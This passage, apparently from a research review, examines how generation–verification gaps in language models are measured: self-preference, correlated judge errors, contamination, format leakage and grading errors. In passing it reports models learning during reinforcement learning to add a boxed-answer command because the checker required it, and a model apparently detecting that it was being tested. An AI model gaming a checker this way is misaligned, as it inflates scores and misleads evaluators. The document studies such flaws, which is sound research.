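*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids confusing family with ability by giving every verifier the same wrong answers. It used six small models that handle text and images, and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers the six had produced, so every acceptance was a mistake. The judging took place in a fresh conversation, and the verifier was not told which model had written the answers.

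Some verifiers accept more answers of every kind, and some generators write more convincing errors. The researchers used a statistical model that accounts for both tendencies and estimates how much the odds of acceptance rise when the verifier wrote the answer itself. The odds rose for all six language models, by factors of 2.3 to 8.5. At these factors, a verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

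A model's general preference for its own style could produce the same result. To test for that, Jin and colleagues had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Averaged over the models, the preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Much of this average comes from one model, Gemma 4, whose difference was 26 points. The other five average 3.3 points, and for two of them the difference was negative. The models' extra acceptance of their own errors is therefore well established, but it is less certain how much of it is specific to errors.

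The most likely mechanism is the one in the babysitting example. When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. In a stricter count, only 8% were correct. A verifier that accepted any answer that matched this second attempt let through about 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% for an ordinary check. Hiding the candidate answer prevents it from influencing the model, but doesn't correct the misreading of the image that led to it.

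Asking a narrower question worked better. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model answers again without being given the candidate answer, then turns any disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. A fresh call to the same model answers that question from the image, without being given either answer. A last call decides which answer the observation supports. Averaged over the five datasets, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from 55.5% to 61.2%. It also cut the share of right answers accepted, from about 84% to 62%, so the benefit is smaller than the drop in false positives suggests.

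The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and at first answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The effect may be weaker for larger models or for problems in plain text.

### Panels that solve instead of checking

If independent solutions are informative enough, a system can use them instead of checking candidates. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers that Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. In one method, each member of a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system then returned the candidate that matched the panel's most common answer.

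On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel chose the right answer 17 times, as often as the oracle. A majority vote among the 12 candidates was right 11 times, and a single model scoring the candidates was right 9 times. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6%, the vote 65.4% and the scoring model 62.2%.

The panel that Liu describes as a verifier only re-solves the problems. On AIME 2024, taking the panel's most common answer directly gave the right answer on 70.0% of problems, compared with 56.7% when the panel was used to select among Qwen's candidates. On the olympiad problems, the difference was less than one percentage point. Liu also acknowledges that a vote among models of very unequal strength does not beat the strongest member.

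Ability explains only part of the advantage. On AIME 2024, panels of different models beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points when the number of answers and the average accuracy were the same. Liu attributes this to the different models' errors coinciding less often. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. Switching to another model in the same family therefore gave most of the reduction, and switching to a different family added little.

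Liu also derives how often a whole panel will be wrong. If the members have average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, and the difficulty of problems follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the probability that all $M$ members fail is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Four independent models that are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong on 0.16% of problems. If the models' errors instead have a correlation of 0.47, that rises to 6.4%, and at 0.68 it rises to 11.2%. Correlated errors do less damage on open-ended mathematics, because the models usually give different wrong answers and so visibly disagree. In Liu's tests, the four models never gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions, often because they all applied the same textbook convention.

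A smaller experiment shows how hard it is to attribute a benefit to using different models. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But on the 29 documents where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The counts are also uncertain, because an automatic matcher identified the errors found using Korean keywords, and most of Claude's reviews in that round were in English.

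### Judges that make the same mistakes

When the members of a panel judge answers instead of solving problems, they often have only two or three possible verdicts, so their errors can't scatter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

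$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On this dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

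The reference answers were majority labels from 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Kohli allowed for this by comparing items with similar levels of human disagreement, and most of the shortfall remained. More elaborate ways of combining the judges' votes recovered at most 11% of it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, consider it unsettled whether such methods help, since another study found that a method designed for correlated judges usually beat majority voting.

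Better judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two responses, using 400 pairs where the better one was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using models from different companies did not noticeably change the correlation, which was 0.42 between frontier models of different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

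The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Yet a panel of only the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3%, with the fewest effective judges of any panel tested. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the frontier models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

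## Test questions and facts the model has already seen

Models trained on the same web pages can share correct answers as well as mistakes. If those pages include an experiment's questions, the measured gap partly reflects memory. Such contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can move the gap in either direction, depending on whether memory helps more with answering or checking.

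Suppose a generator gets every problem in a set right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points. Now suppose 40% of the problems leak into the training data. If the generator memorizes those answers, filtering can't improve its accuracy on the leaked problems, and the average gain falls to 15 points. If only the verifier memorizes them, it can accept exactly the candidates that match the remembered answers, which raises the gain on the leaked problems to 50 points and the average gain to 35. In both cases, the shortfall from the oracle drops to zero on the leaked problems, so a verifier scored by its shortfall looks better than it would without the leak.

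A verifier that compares answers in this way doesn't check the solution itself. It would accept a solution full of errors as long as the final number was right, and grading based only on final answers would count that verdict as correct. The verifier could still be useless on a new problem.

### Questions, answers and worked solutions

The effect depends on what the model saw. Seeing a question without its answer helps little with either generation or verification. If the model saw only the final answer, a verifier that works by comparing answers has all it needs. A generator can repeat that answer too, though its derivation may still be faulty. A worked solution gives the generator a whole argument to reproduce. It may also teach a method that works on other problems, which is ordinary learning rather than a flaw in the experiment.

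Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for such exposure by giving models only the beginning of each problem. They counted how often a model completed the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer. One problem from MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows how often three models completed a problem exactly from its first 60%.

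| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets came out after Qwen2.5. The drop to zero on them, together with Llama's low scores on the older sets, is strong evidence that the Qwen models had seen the older questions.

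The evidence that the models had memorised the answers is weaker. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly and completed almost the same share exactly. Given 40%, it answered 41.2% correctly and completed 39.2% exactly. A model that has reconstructed a question can then solve it, so these answers need not come from memory. Wu and colleagues also point to the coherent reasoning and Python code in the outputs as a sign that the training data contained worked solutions, but a capable model also produces reasoning and code for new problems.

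Several measurements of the gap used Qwen2.5 models on MATH or AIME problems. Song and colleagues, for example, report that relative gain grows with model size for Qwen2.5 on MATH. Larger models may remember more of the test, which could also produce this trend. Earlier exposure to the problems could also explain why AIME was an outlier in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, where models generally gained more from verification by other models on tasks they solved more often. Its AIME problems came from a public wiki of problems and solutions going back to 1983. Reporting the gain separately for contests held before and after each model's release would test this explanation.

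Contamination can also mislead researchers who judge a verifier by how much a model improves when trained on its verdicts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. Rewarding wrong majority answers also raised it, but neither kind of reward helped Llama. Much of the rise came from the Qwen model adapting to the chat format, which had lowered its initial score. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

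They conclude that training on random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways, and the arithmetic rewards gave partial credit for answers that were close. Still, if random rewards can raise a score, a rise after training on a verifier's verdicts is poor evidence that the verdicts were accurate. This is another reason to prefer the gain from filtering, which experimenters measure before any training.

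### Facts invented for the experiment

Outsiders rarely know how often a given problem appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using their 150 invented facts, which cover six subjects, including medicine and politics. One is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each fact came with ten training sentences that expressed it in different words.

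They trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Llama 3.2, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The smaller models had 3 to 4 billion parameters and the larger ones 11 to 14 billion. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure, judge the right cure, and judge a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training. A model might learn to say yes to anything about Hoibalbali, so they also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. Accuracy on such control questions stayed close to its original level. To offset any tendency to agree, they asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

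Verification improved before generation in all eight models. The larger models generally closed the gap sooner, and the smallest Phi-4 model never closed it. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed these changes.

Next, they continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon could no longer state the invented facts. Verification accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those that had trained longer on the invented facts. Later training can therefore reopen a gap that had closed. In the third experiment, described earlier, the training sentences gave a new answer, and the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new.

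One simple explanation could cover all three results, though the experiments did not test it. A model may be able to verify a fact just by recognizing that two names have occurred together, whereas to state the fact it must produce a made-up name piece by piece. The weaker memory, that the names occurred together, could form first, last longer and survive an update. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary facts, because the models learned the invented facts late in training from short, explicit sentences, while models learn most real facts from messier text.

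### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

For commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used public coverage of a fact as a stand-in for the model's exposure to it. People write a lot about the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, less about individual basketball games and very little about old lottery draws. The researchers asked the models about events from 2002 to 2024 and found the same three regimes as in the training experiments. With too little exposure, a model can neither state nor verify a fact. With more, it can verify facts that it can't reliably state, and with enough, it does both well. Recent events had usually reached the last regime. S&P 500 values reached it earlier than basketball scores, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

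Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time (±7 points). It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84% and a gap of 34 points. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle the disagreement.

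Part of this gap may exist because generating a score takes more precision than verifying one. The false scores differed from the true ones by 1 to 10 points. A model that remembers a team's score only as one of five consecutive numbers would guess the exact number 20% of the time. As a verifier, it could accept any score in that range, so it would accept every true score and reject 80% of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 90%, a gap of 70 percentage points, even though it used the same vague memory for both tasks.

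Refusals also widen the gap. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined to answer most questions about less-covered events, and these refusals counted as failures. No model declined to verify a claim, so even blind guesses could earn credit on verification.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and the Technion asked whether models give wrong answers because they never stored a fact or because they can't retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if, given the article's text up to the missing name, it could supply the name or answer a direct question about it. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions without the article, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band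 played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models responded eight times to each test and passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without written reasoning and still failed on 11–12% with it.

However, the standard for knowledge is stricter, because a model must pass all four tests to know a fact but only one of two to have stored it. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to know only 66%, even though every test was equally hard. Results on tests of the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but the scoring still causes part of the reported difference between storage and knowledge.

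The comparison between directions is fairer. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the article's direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions came with four options, none of the 13 models in the study did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. The models could evidently use the link between the two names in both directions, even when they couldn't produce the name without seeing the options.

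Exposure affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. This fits the finding of Davidson and colleagues that stating a fact takes more exposure than recognising it.

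The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning, possibly because they compared different amounts of it. Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with the default amount and found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall directly. Davidson and colleagues compared low with medium effort and found that the extra reasoning barely changed answer accuracy. Most of the benefit may come from the first few lines of reasoning. The kind of fact may matter too, since thinking of related topics could bring back the name of a band but is less likely to bring back a lottery number.

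### Why trivia questions showed almost no gap

Song and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about facts. They had 21 base models answer 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, but filtering changed it by only −2.3 to +0.8 points. They had expected little change, reasoning that a model can answer a trivia question only if it has trained on the fact, and that checking an answer adds little. The recall failures in the later study are evidence against the first of these claims, at least for newer models.

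Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. Accuracy was below 50%, so this can't be true of most of the questions. A modified explanation could still hold, in which each model knew some of the answers thoroughly and others not at all, with few in between. The 128 answers sampled for each question would show whether this was so.

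The difference in definitions could produce the disagreement even if exposure had no effect. A model might always answer the same 40% of questions correctly and the other 60% incorrectly, but recognise the right answer to every question when shown it. Its answer accuracy would be 40% and its verdict accuracy 100%, a gap of 60 points. Filtering would gain nothing, because the model's candidate answers to any one question would be either all right or all wrong. The figures for 2013 basketball are just as ambiguous. Filtering would gain 37 points if GPT-5.4 had an even chance on every game and its own wrong scores were as easy to reject as the altered ones, but nothing if it always got the same half of the games right and the other half wrong.

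The two studies also differed in where the wrong answers came from. In the trivia experiment, the verifier had to reject mistakes that the same model had just made and presumably found likely, whereas Davidson and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves. They also let their models reason before giving a verdict, while Song and colleagues measured the probability that base models assigned to the single word "Correct". Scoring answers this way had sometimes lowered accuracy even on school mathematics, so the trivia result may partly reflect a weak verification method.

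The definitions are the strongest explanation, because they could produce both results from one model and one set of questions. Exposure then determines how many questions fall into each group. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the definitions from those of exposure. Researchers could ask the 21 older models to judge the reference answer and a plausible wrong one for each trivia question. They could also sample many answers about the invented facts while the gap exists and then filter them, which Davidson and colleagues did not do. Until these tests are done, a gap in verdict accuracy on facts is no reason to expect that sampling more answers will help.

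### Keeping memory out of the measurement

Questions written after training are the simplest protection, but they have to be newer than both the generator's and the verifier's training data. They also go out of date. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but anyone testing a 2026 model should assume that it has seen the problems. New contests are also small, and with 30 problems and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points. A lower score on a new contest doesn't prove that the model memorised earlier ones, because the new problems may be harder.

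A program can generate as many new problems as an experimenter wants. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic expressions at each length from 1 to 20 steps. These avoid the problem of memorised answers, but they are a poor choice for studying verification because the obvious way to check a long calculation is to repeat it. Newly generated Sudoku puzzles and logical formulas are better because checking a solution takes less work than finding one.

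Altered problems, such as those Agrawal and colleagues made by changing one condition, are as varied as the original benchmark, but the memorised answer is now wrong. A memorised method may still help. Memory can also lower scores, because a generator may repeat the old answer and a verifier that remembers it may accept it. The score on altered problems may therefore understate how well a model would do on problems it had never seen.

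Invented facts give the experimenter the most control over exactly what the model sees and how often. However, using them requires training the model, which rules out many commercial models, and the resulting tests measure recall and recognition rather than reasoning.

When none of these is practical, an experimenter can at least audit the benchmark. The completion test takes little effort, but it tests only generation. If recognition needs less exposure than recall and outlasts it, a model could fail to complete a single question and still recognise the answers when it acts as verifier. A matching test of verification would show the model the first 60% of a problem and a proposed final answer, but no solution. If it told right answers from wrong ones more often than it did on comparable new problems, it would probably be relying on memory, since it wouldn't have enough of the problem to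 check the answer. Wu and colleagues tested only generation, so we still don't know how much verifiers remember of these benchmarks.

A model may recognise that a question is part of a test even if it has never seen the question before. Davidson and colleagues noticed this in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seemed to detect that they were testing it for made-up answers. In one response about a lottery draw in August 2002, a model accepted the numbers because statements in such prompts often match the dataset they came from. In another, a model judged that the numbers were probably fabricated for a test. Neither judgement was based on knowledge of the draw. If true and false claims look equally specific, such guesses only shift the acceptance rates for both together, leaving balanced accuracy near 50%. If the false claims look artificial, a model can reject them without knowing the facts, and the experiment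 will record a gap that would disappear in ordinary use.

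## Answer formats and grading errors

Answer-format leakage occurs when the way an answer looks reveals or decides whether it counts as correct, without any checking. For example, a model may reject a false claim because it looks artificial. Similarly, if a response stops mid-sentence, a grader that looks for a final answer will mark it wrong, and a verifier can reject it for the same reason without reading the problem.

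### What multiple-choice options reveal

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
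| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, which should make the right one harder to guess. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and they may look different from the ones people wrote. Efforts to remove such cues can also fail. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce this problem.

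A model can learn to reach these scores from the options alone, but models usually get less information from the options. Without the training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A model that also sees the question may ignore the cues in the options.

Options also help a model that does read the question, because it can eliminate some of them or recognise an answer it couldn't recall. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions, with five options and with none. Removing the options lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. Blind guessing probably explains only part of this, since a chatbot that knows 70% of the answers gains 6 points by guessing the rest. Chandak and colleagues found a drop of over 20% across models on the GPQA Diamond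 questions that have a unique answer even without the options.

The answer format alone can create a gap if the generator has to produce an answer without seeing the options that the verifier judges. The gap shrinks when both see the options, because the generator is then also judging listed answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verification helped less on common-sense and specialist knowledge than on mathematics and logic puzzles, and format may be another reason for this. All four knowledge sets come from multiple-choice benchmarks, while the four tasks with the largest gains do not. Running the knowledge questions without options would separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

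### Unfinished and unreadable answers

Experimenters usually limit the length of a response. Song and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and counted a response as correct only if it ended with the right answer, so a long solution could be marked wrong because it reached the limit before giving its answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* allowed 8,192 tokens and discarded any output without the boxed final answer that the prompt required.

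Counting unfinished responses as wrong instead of discarding them can change the measured gap more than the verifier does. Suppose a generator writes 100 responses, of which 50 are right, 30 are wrong and 20 break off without an answer. The verifier accepts 40 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, and rejects all the unfinished ones. Accuracy after filtering is 40 out of 55, or 72.7%. If unfinished responses count as wrong, the generator's accuracy is 50% and the gain is 22.7 points. If the experimenter discards them, the generator's accuracy is 62.5% and the gain is 10.2 points. Under the first rule, a program that accepted every finished response would show a gain of 12.5 points without checking any answers.

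Discarding unfinished responses also introduces bias, because long attempts at hard problems are the most likely to run out of space. The generator's score then covers only the problems it finished. A paper can show this by reporting each model's share of unfinished responses and the gain under both rules.

Verdicts can be unreadable too. Zhou and colleagues count an invalid verdict, such as one from a verifier that ran out of space, as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Other options are to discard it or count it as a rejection. Suppose a verifier judges 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and ten verdicts in each group are unreadable. It accepts 32 of the remaining 40 right answers and 8 of the remaining 40 wrong ones.

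| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Accuracy after filtering | Gain | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 80% | 30 points | 80% |
| Count as half | 74% | 24 points | 74% |
| Count as rejection | 80% | 30 points | 74% |

The half rule suits a user who would toss a coin when the verifier gives no verdict. A system that can generate another answer would treat a missing verdict as a rejection. It would lose some right answers this way but wouldn't accept any more wrong ones.

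Agrawal and colleagues take a vote among four samples, dropping unreadable answers before grouping the rest by answer. Three unreadable samples and one readable one therefore count as agreement, and the system returns the readable answer unchecked. Among cases where the samples disagreed, at least one sample was unreadable in 85 of 694 on JEEBench and 9 of 601 on MATH-500, so the rule matters most on JEEBench, the hardest benchmark.

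### Learning the format instead of the mathematics

Training can teach a model to format its answers correctly, which raises its score even if it solves no more problems. This happened when the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models improved by more than their filtering gain after one round of self-training. Song and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only in the required format, and by flexible match, which is more lenient. Before training, the flexible score was higher. After the first round the difference disappeared, so some of the improvement came from correct answers that exact match had previously rejected.

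Suppose a model starts with 65% on flexible match and 55% on exact match, and filtering raises the exact score to 60%. After training, both scores are 68%. The exact score has risen by 13 points, 8 more than the gain from filtering, but the flexible score has risen by only 3. The 5-point gain from filtering may also be partly due to format, if the verifier tended to reject badly formatted answers. Computing that gain with both scores would show how much of it is.

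Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the method of extracting answers can by itself shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. They also describe models that learned during reinforcement learning to add the boxed-answer command because the checker required it. Song and colleagues warn that changes in response length can similarly inflate apparent improvement. They allow that training on easy problems might really help with harder ones, but in their own experiments saw only the format effect.

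### What the verifier gets to see

Length may influence a verifier that sees the full solution, because a solution that has gone wrong may ramble and a longer one gives the verifier more to object to. Agrawal and colleagues compared solutions that gpt-oss-120b judged flawed with those it judged sound. The probability that a solution judged flawed was longer than one judged sound was 0.58 on GSM8K, 0.59 on MATH-500 and 0.42 on JEEBench (0.5 would mean no relationship). Length therefore had at most a modest influence, and it can't explain why the verifier accepted so few right answers on JEEBench, where the solutions it judged flawed tended to be shorter.

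For every model that Stroebl and colleagues tested, faulty programs that passed the original unit tests followed conventions for naming, line comments and length less closely than correct programs did. A verifier could catch some of these bugs by checking for untidy code, but this would stop working if the generator learned to write neatly. More generally, superficial text can sway model judges whether or not the answer is right.

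To measure how much a response's length and the presence of a final answer help a verifier, an experimenter can score a simple rule that uses only those two cues. Any gain from this rule can be achieved without checking whether the response is correct.

Showing only the final answer removes most of these cues, but the verifier then has little to examine and may have to solve the problem itself. Showing several candidates at once adds a different kind of information. Agrawal and colleagues tell the verifier that the solutions reach different answers, so at most one can be right. A verifier that recognises the right answer among four can then reject the other three without finding an error in them, and all four verdicts will be correct. Its acceptance rates are not comparable with those of a verifier that judges each answer separately. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) notes that a drawback of separate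 judgements is that the model can't compare the choices.

Chandak and colleagues compared these formats on the hardest level of MATH, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered about 52% of the problems correctly without options and scored much higher when it could choose from a list. It scored about 50% in a third format, where it judged each option separately and got a problem right only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one.

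Strict scoring, which counts a problem as correct only if every verdict on it is right, gives a gap of −2 points here and may hide accurate individual verdicts. With four options and independent verdicts, a verifier that is right 84% of the time gets all four right on only 50% of problems. Scoring each verdict separately would give the same verifier a gap of 32 points.

The two scores of about 50% also came from correct answers to partly different problems. Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.43 between the separate judgements and the graded free answers. At these accuracies, the two formats disagreed on about 28% of the problems. The gap can therefore be near zero even when there are many problems that the model can solve but not verify, and about as many that it can verify but not solve.

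### Choosing the wrong answers

When an experimenter supplies the wrong answers, the gap depends partly on how plausible they are. Suppose a model names the right capital half the time and accepts 90% of right answers when asked to verify them. It rejects all implausible wrong answers, such as "Banana" for France, but only 60% of plausible ones, such as "London". Its balanced accuracy is 95% with the implausible answers and 75% with the plausible ones, so the gap falls from 45 points to 25.

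Testing on artificial errors may also understate a trained verifier's false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, but the wrong answers in that test were deliberate corruptions. The model could accept a much higher share of the mistakes that a generator makes naturally.

The most convincing wrong answers often come from the model's own misreadings. In one altered problem from Agrawal and colleagues, Sara earns $4 for each mowing after the first four. A small model's solution counted $4 for every mowing. When the model checked this solution, it quoted the condition word for word and still marked the solution as consistent with it. In 83% of 41 such self-checks, the model discussed the changed condition but approved the solution that misused it. The larger gpt-oss-120b accepted none of the 45 GSM8K answers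 that made this kind of mistake, although the altered problems were chosen partly because it had solved them.

The same wrong answer can therefore be easy for one verifier to reject and hard for another. A paper that uses invented or altered answers needs to state how the researchers produced them, and ideally report results for near misses and obvious errors separately.

### When the grader is wrong

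One source of grading error is a wrong reference answer. Agrawal and colleagues excluded six of their 198 original GSM8K problems (3%) because the published answer was wrong or the problem did not determine an answer. If they had kept the problems with wrong published answers, a model that solved one correctly would have been marked wrong, and a model that had memorised the published answer would have been marked right.

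More often, the grader fails to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, rule-based checkers are almost always right when they accept a mathematics answer, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct ones. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

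A language model that has the reference answer can recognise many of these equivalents. Chandak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader on the MATH problems when given the reference answers (π = 0.98). Without them, it had to judge correctness itself, and its agreement fell to 0.72. Even a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.97 with the reference. The method works best when each question has a single correct answer, a condition that ruled out more than half of the MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions once the answer options were removed.

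Zhou and colleagues first grade answers with a rule-based checker, then use other string-matching programs and two language models to recheck any answer that it can't parse or marks wrong. This recovers correct answers written in unusual notation. However, nothing rechecks the answers that the first program accepts, so rechecking can only raise measured accuracy. It also can't correct errors in the reference answers.

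Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty programs, as in Stroebl and colleagues' resampling experiment. But stricter tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for the MBPP Python problems accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

Finally, a right answer may rest on bad reasoning, like the Pythia solution that concluded from 10 = 4x that x was 5. Whether this is a grading error depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* prompts the verifier to check whether the reasoning is sound, but grades its verdict against the final answer alone. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, six of them by luck. A verifier that follows the instructions perfectly rejects the six lucky answers along with the 40 wrong ones. Its measured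 true positive rate is then 90%, while a verifier that judged only the final answers could score 100%. Nobody has established a general rate for lucky answers, which must vary with the model and the kind of problem.

### How grading errors distort a gap

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right, and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it marks wrong. A set of answers with a true accuracy of $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

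$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,a$$

If the error rates are the same before and after filtering, subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the first term, and the measured gain is the true gain times $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. This checker would shrink a true gain of 5 points to 4.5. A language model tested as a grader on the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which would shrink the same gain to 2.5.

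Errors that depend on the form of an answer are worse, because they can produce a measured gain when accuracy hasn't improved. For example, a model might give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones in notation the grader can't read. The grader marks all five wrong, so measured accuracy is 57%. A verifier that rejects these five and accepts the rest leaves 57 right answers out of 95, or 60%. Measured accuracy therefore rises by 3 points, although true accuracy is 60% both before and after filtering.

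Grading errors most distort estimates of how well a verifier catches a strong generator's mistakes. Such a generator makes so few mistakes that right answers marked wrong can make up much of the set graded as wrong. Suppose a verifier rejects 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, whatever the generator, and the grader marks a random 3% of right answers wrong. As the generator's accuracy approaches 100%, the verifier's measured rejection rate on answers graded as wrong falls toward 5%, even though it still rejects 70% of the answers that are actually wrong.

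| Generator's true accuracy | Wrong answers rejected, true rate | Wrong answers rejected, measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 70% | 56% |
| 98% | 70% | 31% |

The verifier seems to get much worse as the generator improves, but only the mix of real and false errors has changed.

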